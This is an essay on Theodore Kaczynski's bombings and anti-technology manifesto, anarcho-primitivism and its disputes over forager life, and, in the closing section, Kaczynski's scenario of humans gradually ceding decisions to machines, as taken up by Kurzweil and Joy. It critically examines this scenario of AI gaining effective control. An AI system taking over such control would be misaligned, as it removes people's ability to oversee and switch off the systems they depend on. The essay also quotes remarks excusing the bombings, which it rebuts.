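# Anarcho-primitivism and Kaczynski's anti-technology critique in arguments about AI

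## Kaczynski's bombings and his case against industrial society

Two currents of thought reject modern technology as a whole. One began with Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023), an American mathematician who killed three people with bombs and called for a revolution against the "industrial-technological system", by which he meant modern technology and the economy and large organizations that depend on it. The other is anarcho-primitivism, whose best-known writer, John Zerzan, traces the problem further back, to civilization itself: farming, cities, states and the division of labour.

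### The bombings

Kaczynski taught at the University of California at Berkeley until 1969 and later settled in a cabin near Lincoln, Montana. His first bomb exploded at a Chicago university in 1978. Investigators coined the name "Unabomber" because his early targets were universities and airlines. By 1995, sixteen explosions had killed three people and injured 23, according to Fox News; the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) puts the number of injured at 24.

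The Department of Justice's *Theodore Kaczynski Indicted in Sacramento* (1996) gives the dates and places of the three deaths caused by Kaczynski's bombs. Hugh Scrutton died on 11 December 1985 outside the computer store he owned in Sacramento. Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, died on 10 December 1994 in North Caldwell, New Jersey. Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association, died on 24 April 1995 in Sacramento. The bomb that killed Murray was meant for his predecessor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber Suspect Ordered to California*.

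Bombs maimed two scientists in June 1993. Charles Epstein, a geneticist in San Francisco, lost several fingers. Two days later, David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, was injured in the hands, face and chest, the Minnesota Daily reported. Of the victims named in the federal indictment, only Scrutton and Gelernter worked with computers, though an FBI summary quoted by KIRO 7 lists computer stores, in the plural, among the places Kaczynski attacked.

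In 1995 Kaczynski sent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* a 35,000-word essay and threatened to kill more people unless they printed it. He signed it "FC", for Freedom Club, a group that did not exist. The director of the FBI and the attorney general approved publication in the hope that a reader would recognize the author. The essay appeared that September, and Kaczynski's brother David recognized it. Agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty in January 1998, received life sentences without parole and died in prison in 2023. In a ruling excerpted in JURIST's *Unabomber writings ruling* (2005), a federal appeals court ordered the government to sell his seized papers to help pay the $15 million awarded to his victims.

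### The argument of the manifesto

The essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), has 232 numbered paragraphs, many of which attack the political left. Its case against industrial society has six steps.

1. Human beings need what Kaczynski calls the power process (paragraphs 33–44). It has four elements: a goal, effort towards it, success at a reasonable rate, and autonomy, meaning that people direct the effort themselves. He is less sure of the fourth and allows that some people can do without it. A small group can satisfy the need. Half a dozen people who settle on a goal and reach it together have been through the power process; employees who carry out rigid orders have not. People who go without it become bored, depressed or hostile.

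2. Industrial society has made survival too easy to serve as the goal (38–41, 59–67). Keeping a job takes obedience and a modest effort, so people turn to surrogate activities, artificial goals that they pursue for the sake of fulfilment. Kaczynski's test is to imagine that a person had to spend most of his energy on staying alive, in varied and interesting ways. If he would not then feel seriously deprived without the goal, it is a surrogate. Emperor Hirohito's marine biology was one; love is not. Most scientific research is one too, in Kaczynski's view. Other needs, such as security against nuclear accidents or unemployment, have meanwhile moved out of reach of anything an individual can do.

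3. A technological society has to restrict freedom (93–94, 114–120). By freedom Kaczynski means control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence. Modern production needs the cooperation of enormous numbers of people, so somebody must regulate what they do, and when a decision affects a million people each has on average a one-millionth share in it. He blames neither capitalism nor socialism, since both run on the same technical necessities.

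4. Nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw out the bad (121–124). Advanced medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computing, and on an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Its successes also cause trouble: if doctors cure a hereditary disease, the genes for it spread, and governments will eventually turn to genetic engineering.

5. No reform can protect freedom (99–113, 125–139). Small changes to a long historical trend fade away. Changes large enough to last would transform the whole society in ways nobody can foresee, so reformers will shrink from them. Each new device also looks desirable taken singly, people come to depend on it, and threats to freedom arrive on too many fronts for anyone to fight them one by one. Laws lapse, but inventions stay.

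6. Revolution is therefore easier than reform (140–142). People will make sacrifices for the vision of a new world that they would never make to restrain one technology. Kaczynski wants to overthrow the economic and technological basis of society and not its governments, and he writes that this may or may not involve violence (4, 193). Destruction is the only goal. He offers no design for what comes after, and accepts that many people may die.

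Kaczynski offers less evidence for the first two steps than his confident tone suggests. He illustrates the power process with bored aristocrats and contented frontiersmen but provides no psychological measurements. His test for surrogate activities also proves less than he wants. A chemist might live happily as a hunter and never miss chemistry, but it wouldn't follow that chemistry is a substitute for hunting.

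The car is a better illustration of the fifth step (127). At first cars took nothing from anyone, because people could still walk if they preferred, and those who bought a car could travel faster and farther. As cars became numerous, governments had to regulate them with licences, insurance and traffic laws. Cities spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops. The car was then no longer optional, and even people who walked had to wait at lights designed for drivers. Nobody had decided that people should stop walking. Kaczynski generalizes from this example that a technology introduced as an option often changes society until people have to use it.

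This account of how an option can disappear is hard to fault, but it leaves out the politics. Governments built the roads and planned the suburbs, and some later changed course. Amsterdam and Copenhagen, which were filling with cars in the 1960s, gave a good deal of street space back to walkers and cyclists.

Kaczynski rejects the objection that a revolution against technology is hopeless because technology only ever advances (207–212). He distinguishes small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from organization-dependent technology, which needs a large social organization. He knows of no significant case in which small-scale technology regressed, but says organization-dependent technology can regress when that organization collapses. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels and smiths could still make steel, but the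 aqueducts decayed and nobody rebuilt them. He classes most inventions since the Industrial Revolution as organization-dependent. A handful of craftsmen could hardly build a refrigerator without factory-made parts, for example, and even if they succeeded they would need a generator, copper wire and a suitable gas. He concludes that if the system broke down thoroughly, people would quickly lose refrigeration, and that once it had been gone for a generation or so, rebuilding it would take centuries.

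### Where the ideas came from, and why he killed

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, had already made much of this argument in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. The book is about "technique", Ellul's term for all methods chosen for efficiency, which includes personnel departments and propaganda campaigns as well as machines. He argued that techniques join into a single whole, that people cannot separate its good uses from its bad ones, and that it grows by its own logic under any government. Kaczynski's third and fourth steps come close to restating these claims.

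Unlike Ellul, Kaczynski starts his argument from an evolved human need and ends it with a call to revolution. Ellul, a Christian who rejected violence, kept to diagnosis. His career also weakens Kaczynski's excuse, in paragraph 96, that he had to kill people to make a lasting impression with his message. Ellul found publishers and readers, including Kaczynski, on two continents without hurting anybody.

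In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, the political theorist Sean Fleming (2024) traces these influences using the papers that the FBI took from the cabin and decades of letters. He confirms that Ellul was the main source of the critique of technology. The concepts of the power process and surrogate activities come from popular science, chiefly the work of the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. "Oversocialization", Kaczynski's word for instilling social norms in people too strongly, appears to come from the biologist René Dubos.

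Kaczynski took little from environmentalists, though journalists and some scholars have long called him an ecoterrorist. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to stir up like-minded environmental extremists. But Fleming points out that Kaczynski had not heard of Earth First!, the radical group that commentators most often linked to him, until about 1987, almost a decade after the bombings began. His only core concept from an environmental source was "wild nature", which he took from the historian Roderick Nash. Fleming thinks Kaczynski meant it sincerely, since a version of it appears in a 1969 letter, but Kaczynski cared more about whether people could live unsupervised in a place than about whether it was pristine, and he preferred abandoned wasteland to a national park.

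Fleming concludes that Kaczynski's ideology is anti-technological and not environmentalist in origin or structure. Some of the evidence is Kaczynski's own account of what he had read, which could be self-serving, but Fleming found nothing in the archive that contradicts it. Paragraph 139 of the manifesto independently supports Fleming's conclusion. Kaczynski grants there that a rational plan might one day settle environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the system.

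Lawyers at Kaczynski's trial disputed whether ideas drove the killings at all. His own lawyers, against his strong objections, attributed the bombings to mental illness, and a psychiatrist had provisionally diagnosed him with schizophrenia. He asked to represent himself so that they would not portray him as "a grotesque and repellent lunatic", a phrase quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Retrial Rejected for Unabomber* (2001). Prosecutors argued that he was sane and that his ideology was a cover for hatred. They had a journal entry from April 1971, seven years before the first bomb, in which he gave his motive as "simply personal revenge".

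Fleming notes that Kaczynski goes on in that entry to say he would like revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment", and to predict that people will wrongly deny that he acted out of hatred for what was happening to freedom. The revenge was therefore both personal and political. Fleming accepts that Kaczynski suffered from depression, anxiety and insomnia, for which he sought help several times between 1988 and 1993, but finds little evidence of psychosis or delusion. In his view, psychology may help explain why Kaczynski turned violent, but only the ideology explains why he attacked scientists and executives rather than people against whom he held private grudges. That fits with the FBI's finding that he picked victims at random from library research, since he was choosing a type of person and did not need to know the individuals.

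### Moen's objections

In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen set out to give the manifesto's argument the careful criticism he thought it had never received. Moen argues that the manifesto reads like empirical social science but depends on values that Kaczynski neither states nor defends.

Moen's main objection is that Kaczynski judges natural and technological harms by different standards. Kaczynski admits that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says he could accept the risk stoically (69). Moen asks why a modern person could not be equally stoical about carcinogens or bureaucrats. Kaczynski worries about power plants failing and officials oppressing people, but not about the rains failing or tribes oppressing their members. He also gives almost no weight to technology's benefits, though average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled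 worldwide since the late eighteenth century, thanks to such things as sewers, vaccines and antibiotics. Moen also rejects the assumption that a technological society must end in either extinction or something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Kaczynski never argues for this assumption, and in a later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), he insists that no society can predict its own behaviour for long.

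A defender of Kaczynski could answer some of Moen's criticisms. Moen overstates when he writes that Kaczynski considers only the negative effects of technology. Kaczynski acknowledges in the manifesto's first paragraph that people live longer, and in paragraph 128 that electricity, plumbing and the telephone each looked like a clear gain. Moen also misreads paragraph 76 as a complaint that even the freedom to live in the wild is worthless because society grants it. The opportunity Kaczynski discusses there is the chance to go through the power process. His complaint about living in the wild is the more ordinary one that little wild country is left (paragraph 73).

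Political philosophers in the republican tradition, including Philip Pettit, defend a similar asymmetry. They hold that living under another person's power, even a kind master's, is a different kind of wrong from being constrained by nature. Kaczynski says much the same in paragraph 94, but his definition of freedom there also includes defence against whatever threats the environment contains. A parent who can do nothing for a child with diphtheria lacks that defence. By his own definition, then, medicine has given people some freedom as well as taken some away, and he needed to weigh the gains against the losses. He never does so, and in paragraph 86 he says that he would oppose industrial society even if most people were well satisfied with it.

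Moen thinks two of Kaczynski's worries hold up. The first is that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do. No one knew, for example, that the printing press would set off the Reformation. The second is that nobody is well placed to hold a technology back, because a group that abstains from it falls behind the groups that use it. Moen notes that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who favour using technology to enhance human beings, have similar fears. They conclude that the world needs stronger institutions and more international cooperation.

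### Whether reform is impossible

The argument therefore depends on the fifth step, that reform cannot work. Without it, someone could accept everything Kaczynski says about human needs and lost freedom and still become a reformer.

Kaczynski's general argument that the system cannot be reformed is weaker than it looks. He concedes that his first principle of history, that small changes to a trend do not last, is "almost a tautology" (paragraph 101). He can count any reform that fades as confirmation and explain any that lasts by saying it was already moving with the trend, as he does with the American Revolution (109). He also calls his principles rules of thumb with exceptions (110), although he says in paragraph 2 that there is no way to reform the system.

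The record since 1995 is mixed. Kaczynski listed ozone depletion among the problems whose outcome nobody knew (169). Governments had already agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and under it they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals responsible, so the ozone layer is recovering. Refrigerators used to contain those chemicals and now work without them. This counts against the fourth step as much as the fifth, since engineers removed a bad part of the technology and kept the good one. Kaczynski anticipates this objection in paragraph 139, where he argues that the system may well solve environmental problems because it needs to, but that preserving freedom is not in its interest.

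A fair test, then, would be a law that protects individuals from a technology of control that powerful organizations want to use. One such law, passed by the United States Congress in 1988 and still in force, bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests to staff and applicants. A defender of Kaczynski could point out that many employers now track their workers with software, which is the sort of thing he meant when he said that threats come on many fronts. The law shows that a particular barrier can hold for decades, but not that such barriers together keep up with new threats.

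Kaczynski relied most heavily on the example of genetic engineering. He predicted that no code of ethics confining it to a minor role could last long (124). Three decades later, doctors use gene therapy on patients, as he expected, but many countries forbid changes that children would inherit. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Kaczynski would answer that the technology remains available and that the barrier will eventually fall (133). It may, but he is asking for permanent protection, and no period of restraint, however long, could prove that the protection is permanent.

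He does not hold revolution to the same standard. He writes that industrial society would "maybe" grow back after its destruction, and leaves the problem to whoever is alive in 500 or 1,000 years (212). His historical examples don't help his case much either. He cites the French and Russian revolutions to show what committed minorities can do (142, 181), but each overthrew the old order in one country, while his own revolution has to be worldwide (195). The Russian revolutionaries also went on to build heavy industry as fast as they could.

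## Anarcho-primitivism and its break with Kaczynski

In the first sentence of his manifesto, Kaczynski calls the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race. Anarcho-primitivists think the disaster began about ten thousand years earlier. They hold that people lost their freedom when they took up farming, or even before that, and that factories and computers only made the loss worse. John Zerzan corresponded with Kaczynski in the 1990s and defended his ideas, but within a decade the two had fallen out, partly over how hunter-gatherers lived.

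### From Detroit to Eugene

Fredy Perlman, a writer and printer in Detroit, published *Against His-Story, Against Leviathan!* in 1983. "Leviathan" was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and Perlman used it for a machine made of human beings. In his account, the first Leviathan arose in Sumer, where people who had dug irrigation ditches together came to dig them under a king. Their neighbours could flee, submit or raise their own armies, and those who raised armies became Leviathans too. This account explains how states spread better than it explains why people submitted to the first one.

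Perlman also wrote for *Fifth Estate*, a Detroit paper founded in 1965. In the 1970s its editors turned away from the conventional left and came to see technology itself as a system of domination. Zerzan published an essay on time in the paper in 1983. David Watson, one of the paper's main writers, shared Zerzan's wish to abolish "technological civilization, capital and domination", but in a reply excerpted in Fifth Estate's *John Zerzan* he wrote that the essay had dampened his enthusiasm.

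Zerzan, born in Oregon in 1943, had been a social worker and a Marxist of sorts in San Francisco. According to Eugene Weekly's profile *Don’t We Live in a Utopia* (2026), he was reading in a university library in 1981 when he came across the historian of religion Mircea Eliade's description of a human longing for a mythical age before time existed. Zerzan wondered whether people had once lived that way and turned to anthropology to find out. Another anarchist, Bob Black, later described him as a religious thinker looking for the original sin, and Zerzan grants some truth in that. In the 2000s he helped edit *Green Anarchy*, a magazine in Eugene, Oregon, that spread these ideas.

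### Zerzan's account of the fall

Zerzan argues that symbolic culture led to the division of labour, which led to domestication. He thinks each of these cut people off from the world and from one another, which he calls alienation, and gave some people power over the rest.

Symbolic culture is the use of words, numbers, pictures, calendars and the like to stand for other things. Zerzan argues that people who deal with the world through symbols begin to treat it as something to arrange and control. Counting helps an owner keep track of a herd, and measured time lets an overseer set a working day. In VICE's *The Anarcho-Primitivist Who Wants Us All to Give Up Technology*, Zerzan recalls that when he picked strawberries as a boy, he could tell within seconds when the noon whistle would blow. He was proud of this then, but now sees it as a sign of how thoroughly measured time controlled his life.

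Zerzan's archaeological evidence is that early humans made skilful stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone painted a cave. In *Future Primitive* (1994), he infers that they were intelligent enough to use symbols but didn't need them. But in 2014 archaeologists reported a much older marking, a zigzag scratched on a shell in Java around half a million years ago, probably by *Homo erectus*. Zerzan concedes that language is the most speculative part of his case, since nobody knows when speech began, and he is drawn to the idea, supposedly held by Freud, that people were originally telepathic.

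He judges tools by the division of labour they require. He accepts a tool that anybody can make but rejects one that requires specialists and a hierarchy to coordinate them, much as Kaczynski distinguishes small-scale from organization-dependent technology. As evidence, he points to the work that modern devices require. A friend of his in Detroit used to ask people who wanted to keep their technology whether they would go down the mine for the metal. It's a good question, but it bears more directly on who does the worst jobs than on whether specialization itself is harmful.

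Zerzan has better evidence about domestication. Skeletons from many regions show that early farmers were shorter and had more disease than the foragers before them, and farming produced stores of food that could support a class of people who did not farm. But farming and hierarchy are only loosely linked. The peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast had hereditary nobles and slaves while living mainly on salmon, without farms. In Mesopotamia, villagers grew crops for about four thousand years before the first states appeared. Hierarchy seems to depend more on a surplus that someone can store and guard than on whether the food was farmed.

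Zerzan has applied the same scheme to chatbots. Zerzan and Artxmis (2023) wrote in *Eugene Weekly* that people were now outsourcing thinking itself, though they insisted that the machines do not actually think. They then asked whether symbolic culture is worth so much if a machine can replicate it so easily. These two claims are in tension, because if chatbots do not think, they have copied the products of thought, which tells us little about the value of thinking. They also credited Alan Turing with predicting in 1950 that people would become more like machines. Turing actually predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

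Zerzan's (2023) argument in *Yes, Collapse* is more sweeping. He borrows the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's idea that a civilization responds to each crisis by becoming more complex, which requires more energy. He sees "the rule of AI" as a late stage of this process and urges readers to embrace the collapse he expects to follow.

### How hunter-gatherers lived

Zerzan's argument depends on the foraging life having been good, or at least free. He claims that for 99 percent of the human past people lived in small bands without war, patriarchy or hierarchy (Zerzan, 2022). Primitivists usually add that foragers hardly had to work.

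This last claim goes back to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who argued in "The Original Affluent Society" that people can be rich by wanting little. His best-known example was the !Kung, a Bushman people of the Kalahari. Richard Lee had counted their working days at Dobe, in Botswana, over four weeks in 1964, and from his count Sahlins derived a working week of about 15 hours. But that covered only hunting and gathering. Lee published fuller figures in *The !Kung San* (1979):

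| Hours per week | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Making and mending tools | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Housework, including preparing food | 15.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

The total leaves out childcare. In *The Truth About Primitive Life*, Kaczynski (2008) made the same correction from prison, where he had to rely on other people's summaries of Lee. He added that Lee may have visited in the season when the !Kung worked least, and that other peoples worked harder. The Siriono of Bolivia hunted every other day for at least eleven hours, or about 38 hours a week, not counting other work. Two Australian groups in Sahlins's own essay spent about 26 and 36 hours a week on food and weapons alone, and the first group had no children to feed.

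Primitivists sometimes reply that recent foragers survive only on poor land, and that life was easier when foragers had the fertile places to themselves. Kaczynski doubts this. He knew the wild foods of the eastern United States well, and describes how a person can gather a day's supply of black walnuts in an hour but then spend most of the day cracking them. He also argues that if food had been so plentiful, people would have had no reason to keep moving. They would have settled, accumulated wealth and formed the hierarchies that primitivists detest, as happened on the Northwest coast.

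The corrected figures weaken the primitivists' case less than they seem to. An American with a 40-hour job still has to shop, cook and clean, while Lee's 42-hour figure already includes most of that work. Mark Dyble and colleagues reported in 2019 that among the Agta of the Philippines, people who mainly foraged worked about ten hours a week less than those who mainly farmed. Kaczynski himself thinks foragers had the better working life, because they took no orders and could see the point of what they did. Allen, in *The Woods*, observes that much of the essay actually celebrates primitive life.

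Kaczynski is harsher about relations between the sexes. Even at Dobe, the favourite example of equality, men did about two-thirds of the talking in mixed discussions, and families married girls in their early teens to much older men. One woman recalled running away repeatedly. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull wrote that women among the Mbuti of the Congo were in no way inferior, but in the same books he described husbands beating their wives. Some Australian Aboriginal men clubbed young women who fled forced marriages. Kaczynski also reports contrary evidence that Siriono men never beat their wives and that Siriono women ate as well as the men or better.

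Kaczynski is even-handed about violence too. He cites raids in the Andaman Islands and killings among the Inuit, but says that murder was almost unknown among the Siriono and that nothing foragers did compares with modern war. Lee's own research supports him. It traced 22 killings among the !Kung between 1920 and 1955, or about 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the rate in the United States today. Most arose from personal quarrels and feuds. Organized fighting may also be old. Archaeologists at Nataruk in Kenya found the remains of at least 27 foragers who died around ten thousand years ago, and ten of the skeletons show signs of a violent death.

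Kaczynski wrote to Zerzan four times in 2003 and 2004 asking for evidence of equality between the sexes. By Kaczynski's account, Zerzan sent photocopies of general statements, called Kaczynski's sources out of date and refused to let him publish the letters. Zerzan later told VICE that Kaczynski had been "fiddling with the sources". For example, he said Kaczynski had portrayed primitive societies as routinely suppressing gay people, when the source described a ritual lasting a few days during which all sex was forbidden. Kaczynski's claim in the published essay is narrower. He mentions two peoples and warns that what held for one group of Bushmen need not hold for all. Even if Zerzan is right about that example, he has not answered the evidence on forced marriage and beatings.

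He could have replied better by challenging Kaczynski's heavy reliance on the Siriono, whom Kaczynski considers closer to "pure" hunter-gatherers than the !Kung or the Mbuti. The anthropologist Allyn Stearman later showed that the Siriono were the survivors of a much larger people. Epidemics had killed most of them in the 1920s, and ranchers and soldiers were hunting down the rest. Their long working hours and their habit of abandoning the sick may have had more to do with being refugees than with being foragers.

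Later anthropology supports a modest version of the primitivist picture. Some nomadic foragers, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, have no chiefs and little property, and a person who dislikes being bossed can move to another camp. These groups show that people can live without rulers. But other foragers had slaves, so giving up farming would not by itself get rid of rulers.

### Why they parted

That result weakens Zerzan's argument far more than Kaczynski's. Zerzan wants to end domination, so it matters a great deal to him whether people without farms dominated one another. In his words, "Anti-authoritarian means anti-civilization." Kaczynski says he too favours equality between men and women, but he wants only to destroy the industrial system and could accept almost any society that came after.

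Zerzan and Kaczynski each think the other has chosen the wrong target. In *A Conversation with John Zerzan on Direct Action, School Shootings, Authenticity, Veganism*, a 2021 interview by Ishkah, Zerzan complained that a purely anti-technological position leaves Kaczynski unable to say whether he wants to bring back the Middle Ages, which Zerzan does not want. But Kaczynski has a practical reason for focusing on industry. He thinks that if large-scale industry broke down thoroughly, it might stay down for centuries, but that a revolution could never abolish farming because peasants would go on planting grain.

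Kaczynski also wanted to keep leftists out of the anti-technology movement. In *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski (2010) defines leftists as all those who think that racism, sexism, gay rights, animal rights and social justice are among the world's most important issues, which would include most green anarchists. He argues that such people flock to any new resistance movement, outnumber its founders and turn it into another campaign for their usual causes, citing Earth First! as an example. In the manifesto he adds that leftists seek to bind the whole world together, so they would need advanced technology and never give it up (214). His worry about losing focus is reasonable, but his argument about technology hardly applies to green anarchists who want to abolish cities.

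The manifesto's "FC" called themselves anarchists, but Kaczynski's idea of a movement grew steadily less anarchist. According to a timeline in Slade's *Does the Unabomber Have Any Relevance to Anarchism?*, he broke with anarchism publicly in 2006, in his answer to a Turkish primitivist. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), he takes lessons from Lenin's Bolsheviks and recommends a small, disciplined organization with a single concrete goal, which would prepare for a crisis in the system. Primitivists had learned the opposite lesson from the Bolsheviks. Perlman had written a satirical manual for revolutionary leaders in the 1970s, and his circle read the French theorist Jacques Camatte, who thought that every political organization turns into a gang.

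Watson wrote the most searching primitivist response to the bombings, *The Unabomber And The Future Of Industrial Society*, under the pen name T. Fulano (1996). He noticed that the supposed group "FC" resembled the worst sort of clandestine, authoritarian leftist cell. He rejected the idea of one overriding goal, because people who love particular places and other people have many aims. He called the bomber a maniac and most of the victims little more than bystanders. But he also wrote that "we need neither condemn nor condone him", and compared the three deaths with the far larger number of people the American military had killed in Iraq. Watson grants that this comparison is inadequate. It is, because a government's killings do not make it any harder to condemn the murder of a man outside his computer shop.

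Zerzan has gone back and forth on Kaczynski's violence. In 1995 he told *The New York Times* that it was "kind of unfortunate" that such ideas needed spectacular violence to get into print. Sherman's *Anarchy in the USA*, which quotes the remark, calls him a lifelong pacifist. That description is hard to reconcile with the statements Ishkah collected. Zerzan called the people Kaczynski attacked "little Eichmanns", after the Nazi official who organized deportations to the death camps, and hoped that Kaczynski might one day be remembered like John Brown, who took up arms against slavery. In 2021 he said that the targets had become "relatively more appropriate" as the bombs became more lethal, though the last bomb killed Gilbert Murray, who was not the man Kaczynski meant to kill. In 2026 Zerzan told *Eugene Weekly* that he had never advocated sending bombs by mail, but that "maybe it's somebody's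 way to go".

### Whether billions of people could live this way

Other anarchists attacked primitivism itself. Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist who had written about ecology since the 1950s, argued in *Social Anarchism or Lifestyle Anarchism* (1995) that primitivists romanticize foragers and blame machines for what capitalism does with them. He hoped that automation would free people from drudgery and give them time to govern their own towns. In "Why I Am Not a Primitivist" (2001), Jason McQuinn, editor of *Anarchy: A Journal of Desire Armed*, welcomed the primitivists' criticism of civilization but objected that they idealized one kind of past society, when people have to start from the lives they lead now. Watson himself gave up the primitivist label in 1997.

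The world's population is a harder problem than any of these. More than eight billion people are alive, and nearly half of them depend on food grown with fertilizer made using industrial energy. In 1800, before most countries industrialized, the world supported about one billion people. Estimates of the population before farming run to around ten million. Kaczynski's programme could therefore support roughly one in eight of the people alive today, and Zerzan's about one in eight hundred.

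Kaczynski admits that many people will die if the system breaks down suddenly, but he gives three reasons for bringing it down anyway (167–169). The first is that the system will fall only if it is already in serious trouble, and the bigger it grows, the worse its fall will be, so hastening the end may save lives. The second is that freedom and dignity matter more to "many of us" than a long life. The third is that the system's survival might cause more suffering than its collapse.

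The first defence assumes that the number of people at risk keeps growing. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s and then decline, so a collapse brought on now could well kill more people than one in the distant future. The second defence is an argument for risking one's own life, but it gives nobody the right to decide for a diabetic in Lagos that she should die for the sake of dignity. The third might justify a gamble if Kaczynski could show that the alternative is worse for nearly everyone, but he says only that the alternative is uncertain. Kaczynski also warns that people will one day depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would be suicide. Watson replied that people already depend on machines this heavily, and that Kaczynski is therefore recommending suicide.

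Primitivists usually speak of a gradual transition, in which people relearn old skills and have fewer children. Zerzan is inconsistent even about the pace. Sherman reports that he accepted that numbers would fall "fairly quickly". When Ishkah asked him how the change would happen, he said that it was hard to answer, and that people could pose such questions properly only once they had got there. He conceded to Eugene Weekly that many infants died in foraging societies, and said he did not know whether this was avoidable. Studies of recent foragers suggest that about four children in ten die before age fifteen. The profile also mentions disabled people who need modern technology to live, and he has no answer for them either.

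A gradual decline would at least avoid mass death, but it would be slow. If women everywhere had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, so getting from eight billion people to ten million would take nearly ten generations, or close to three hundred years. Meanwhile, somebody would have to keep the fertilizer plants, hospitals and power stations running for a shrinking and elderly population, which means keeping the specialists and the hierarchies too. Every country would also have to take part, because any that kept its machines and its population could overrun the others, as Perlman's Leviathans did.

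## The passage on machines making decisions, and its place in AI debates

Near the end of his 1995 manifesto, Kaczynski argues that if industrial society survives, it will lead to one of several bad futures. About a page of this argument became well known among technologists because Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy reprinted it. Both took his reasoning seriously but rejected his solution.

### Three futures

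Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can (172). Machines would then do all the work, leaving open who makes the decisions.

Paragraph 173 considers the case in which machines make the decisions. Kaczynski refuses to guess how they would behave and says only that the human race would be at their mercy. Most of the paragraph explains how this could happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. As society becomes more complex and machines become more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions because those decisions "will bring better results than man-made ones". Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount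 to suicide".

An electricity grid shows how this could happen. Suppose that software at first advises the engineers in a control room, who check its advice and usually find it better than their own judgment. They begin to check less often. The company then connects millions of batteries and solar panels, more than any engineer could coordinate by hand, and hires fewer engineers. Each step cuts costs and prevents some blackouts. After twenty years, the engineers could not keep the electricity on without the software.

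People become unable to switch off a machine that makes good decisions only if they also give up the skills, staff and spare equipment they would need to manage without it. They can choose to keep these. Airlines still train pilots to fly by hand, although autopilots do most of the flying. Keeping these reserves costs money, so Kaczynski needs a reason to think that people will stop paying for them, and in 1995 he offered little beyond the growing complexity of society.

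If people do keep control of the machines, Kaczynski thinks a tiny elite will hold it (174). Ordinary people might control their own cars or personal computers, but not the large systems. He says this is already true, but the future elite will have better techniques for controlling the masses and will no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the masses, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everybody, provide wholesome hobbies and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied, but it would also have to engineer people to lose their need for the power process or to satisfy it with something harmless. Kaczynski grants that such people might be happy, but compares them to domestic animals.

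Kaczynski predicts that if computer scientists fail to build such machines, simpler ones will still take over simple tasks, and less able workers will struggle to find jobs (175). Employers will demand ever more training, reliability and docility from the rest. He also describes, with contempt, a mixed outcome in which machines do the important work while people shine one another's shoes and drive one another around in taxis (176).

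Kaczynski admits that other futures are possible but can think of no plausible one that is more palatable (177). He omits an obvious alternative, a society in which many people share control of the machines through elections, courts or public ownership. Instead, he moves from human control to elite control in a single sentence. Elsewhere he argues that each person's share in a decision affecting a million people is negligible. A single vote does have a negligible effect, but millions of voters can still remove a government that regards them as a useless burden.

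### Kurzweil's quotation and Joy's essay

Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects people to merge with intelligent machines, printed the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. He had given part of the book to Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in the autumn of 1998. Joy found the passage the most troubling part. He began giving the book to friends and watching how they reacted when they discovered who had written the passage.

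Joy (2000) quoted paragraphs 172 to 174 in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He nevertheless saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". The publisher of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* later printed that sentence as an endorsement, but replaced "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]".

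Joy's quotation stops before Kaczynski discusses the future in which AI fails, and before paragraph 179, where he concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". Read alone, the three quoted paragraphs are a warning about AI, and one could respond by not building it, but in the full manifesto Kaczynski predicts a bad outcome whether or not AI succeeds.

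Joy mainly feared that genetically engineered organisms, robots and molecule-sized machines might copy themselves, so that a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage. The drift Kaczynski described, by contrast, requires the cooperation of a whole society. Joy came closer to Kaczynski's concern when he asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about people merging with robots. Hillis, who seemed at peace with the prospect, said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Paragraph 173 describes the loss of control in the same way.

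Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was biological weapons. The United States abandoned its programme unilaterally, because such weapons are hard to create but easy to duplicate, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries. Joy admitted that policing commercial research would be harder and would mean some loss of privacy. He also asked scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme.

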